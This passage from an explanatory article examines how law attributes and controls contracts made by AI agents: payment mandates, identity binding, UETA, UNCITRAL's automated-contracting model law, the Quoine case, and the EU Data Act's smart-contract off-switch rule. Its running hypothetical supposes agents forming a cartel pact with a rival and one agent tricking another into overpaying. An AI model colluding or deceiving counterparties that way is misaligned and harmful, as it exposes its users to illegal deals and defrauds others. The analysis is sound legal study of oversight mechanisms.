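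They also propose identity binding, which confirms who a person or company is and links that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. The identity need not be public, and a trusted intermediary could hold it in case of a lawsuit. Services such as banks already check their users' identities, but Chan and colleagues wrote that no comparable system existed for dealings between agents. Identity binding would give the first bicycle maker somebody to sue, but it would not stop the contract from paying.

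Payment mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised, are closer to everyday use. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, relies on them. If the user is present, they sign a mandate for the exact goods and price. If the agent will buy without them later, they sign instructions in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. A shop or bank can check that the purchase matches the mandate, which also serves as evidence if the user disputes the payment.

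In effect, a mandate is a spending cap with an expiry date that outsiders can verify. It limits what the agent can spend through companies that check mandates, but not what an agent with its own key can pay straight from a blockchain address. A mandate to buy 10,000 cells for at most $40 each would also allow every purchase under the pact, because the harm lies in the promise to the rival, not in any single payment. A valid mandate shows that the user authorised a purchase, but doesn't give the user a right to reverse it.

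### Whose contract it is

AI agents are not legal persons, so the law has to attribute their contracts to someone else, usually whoever uses them. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that lets electronic agents form a contract even if no person knew what they did or reviewed the terms. A firm therefore could not escape a lawful deal made by its agent just because a manager didn't know about it.

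The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. Under it, a contract is not invalid merely because an automated system formed it or because its terms are in computer code. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding who a system's actions are attributed to. If they don't, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to perform them.

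Under the model law, a party also cannot rely on an action by the other party's system if the other party could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew or should have known that. If the supplier's agent tricked a bicycle maker's agent into paying $4,000 for a $40 cell, the bicycle maker might not be held to the deal. A firm that had told its agent to get the lowest price by any means would find it harder to argue that a pact with its rival was unexpected. The model law has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

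An exchange that reverses a deal between programs without a right to do so can be held in breach of contract. In April 2017, after a fault at the exchange Quoine, a trading program belonging to the firm B2C2 sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2, because Quoine's terms made completed orders irreversible. The majority also rejected the argument that the trades were void for mistake. In deciding this, they looked at what the programmer had known, because the program could only do what he had written. That reasoning is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, because its developer may not foresee its offers.

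Attribution doesn't make every deal enforceable. The $40 pact is probably an illegal cartel, so a court would treat it as void while the smart contract kept holding the deposits. DiMatteo and Poncibò argue in *Quandary of Smart Contracts and Remedies* that contract law still applies to smart contracts in such cases, through claims that people bring to courts or arbitrators afterwards.

Legal systems have dealt with this kind of automatic enforcement before. Raskin's *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts* (2017) discusses devices that lenders install in cars to disable them remotely if the borrower breaks the loan agreement. Raskin regards smart contracts as a similar form of self-help, which courts and legislatures should not discourage. He also distinguishes strong smart contracts from weak ones by how hard they are to revoke or change. By that measure, a right to cancel makes a strong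 contract weaker, and the lender's device is fairly weak because the lender can switch the car back on.

### The EU's rule on stopping smart contracts

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires a way to stop smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, Article 36 requires these contracts to have robust access controls and a mechanism for terminating or interrupting them safely. The code must also match the agreement, and the person responsible must archive the code and the transaction data.

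The article does not specify who should be able to stop the contract or when they may do so. As the calculation above shows, those choices determine how much the other side can rely on the deal. Giving one side an unlimited right to stop the contract might both satisfy the article and make that side's promises worthless.

Article 36 may be deleted. The European Commission proposed this in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU rules on data and technology. A compromise text of May 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), keeps the deletion for three reasons: the EU has no agreed standards for terms such as "robustness", it is unclear how to assess whether a contract complies, and a termination mechanism may be incompatible with public blockchains whose records nobody can change. A policy paper from the Frankfurt School (2026) also supports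 the deletion and calls the article impracticable.

Marino and Juels showed in 2016 that a contract on a blockchain with unchangeable records can contain its own off switch, as long as the drafters include one from the start. Using the switch stops new payments but leaves the record of past ones intact. This weakens the objection about unchangeable records, though it still holds for contracts already deployed without a switch, which nobody can now make compliant.

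The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), published on November 24, reported that negotiations could begin once the European Parliament had adopted its own position. EU leaders had asked for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026. Article 36 remains in force until the Parliament and the Council agree on the new law and it takes effect.

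It would not cover the $40 pact, which fixes a price and involves no data sharing, but it might cover the contract through which the supplier's agent sold the order list. The duty falls first on the vendor of the application that uses the smart contract. If there is no vendor, it falls on anyone whose business involves deploying smart contracts for others as part of carrying out a data-sharing agreement.

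If the supplier's agent used a contract from a commercial template service, the service would probably have to comply. If a company sold the supplier an agent whose functions include writing and deploying such contracts, that company might count as the vendor, even though it never saw this contract. But if the supplier assembled its own agent from a general-purpose language model, and the agent wrote the code from scratch, then on a literal reading nobody would have to provide the off switch. The model's developer did not sell a smart-contract application, the supplier makes batteries and deployed the contract for itself rather than for others, and the agent cannot owe a legal duty.
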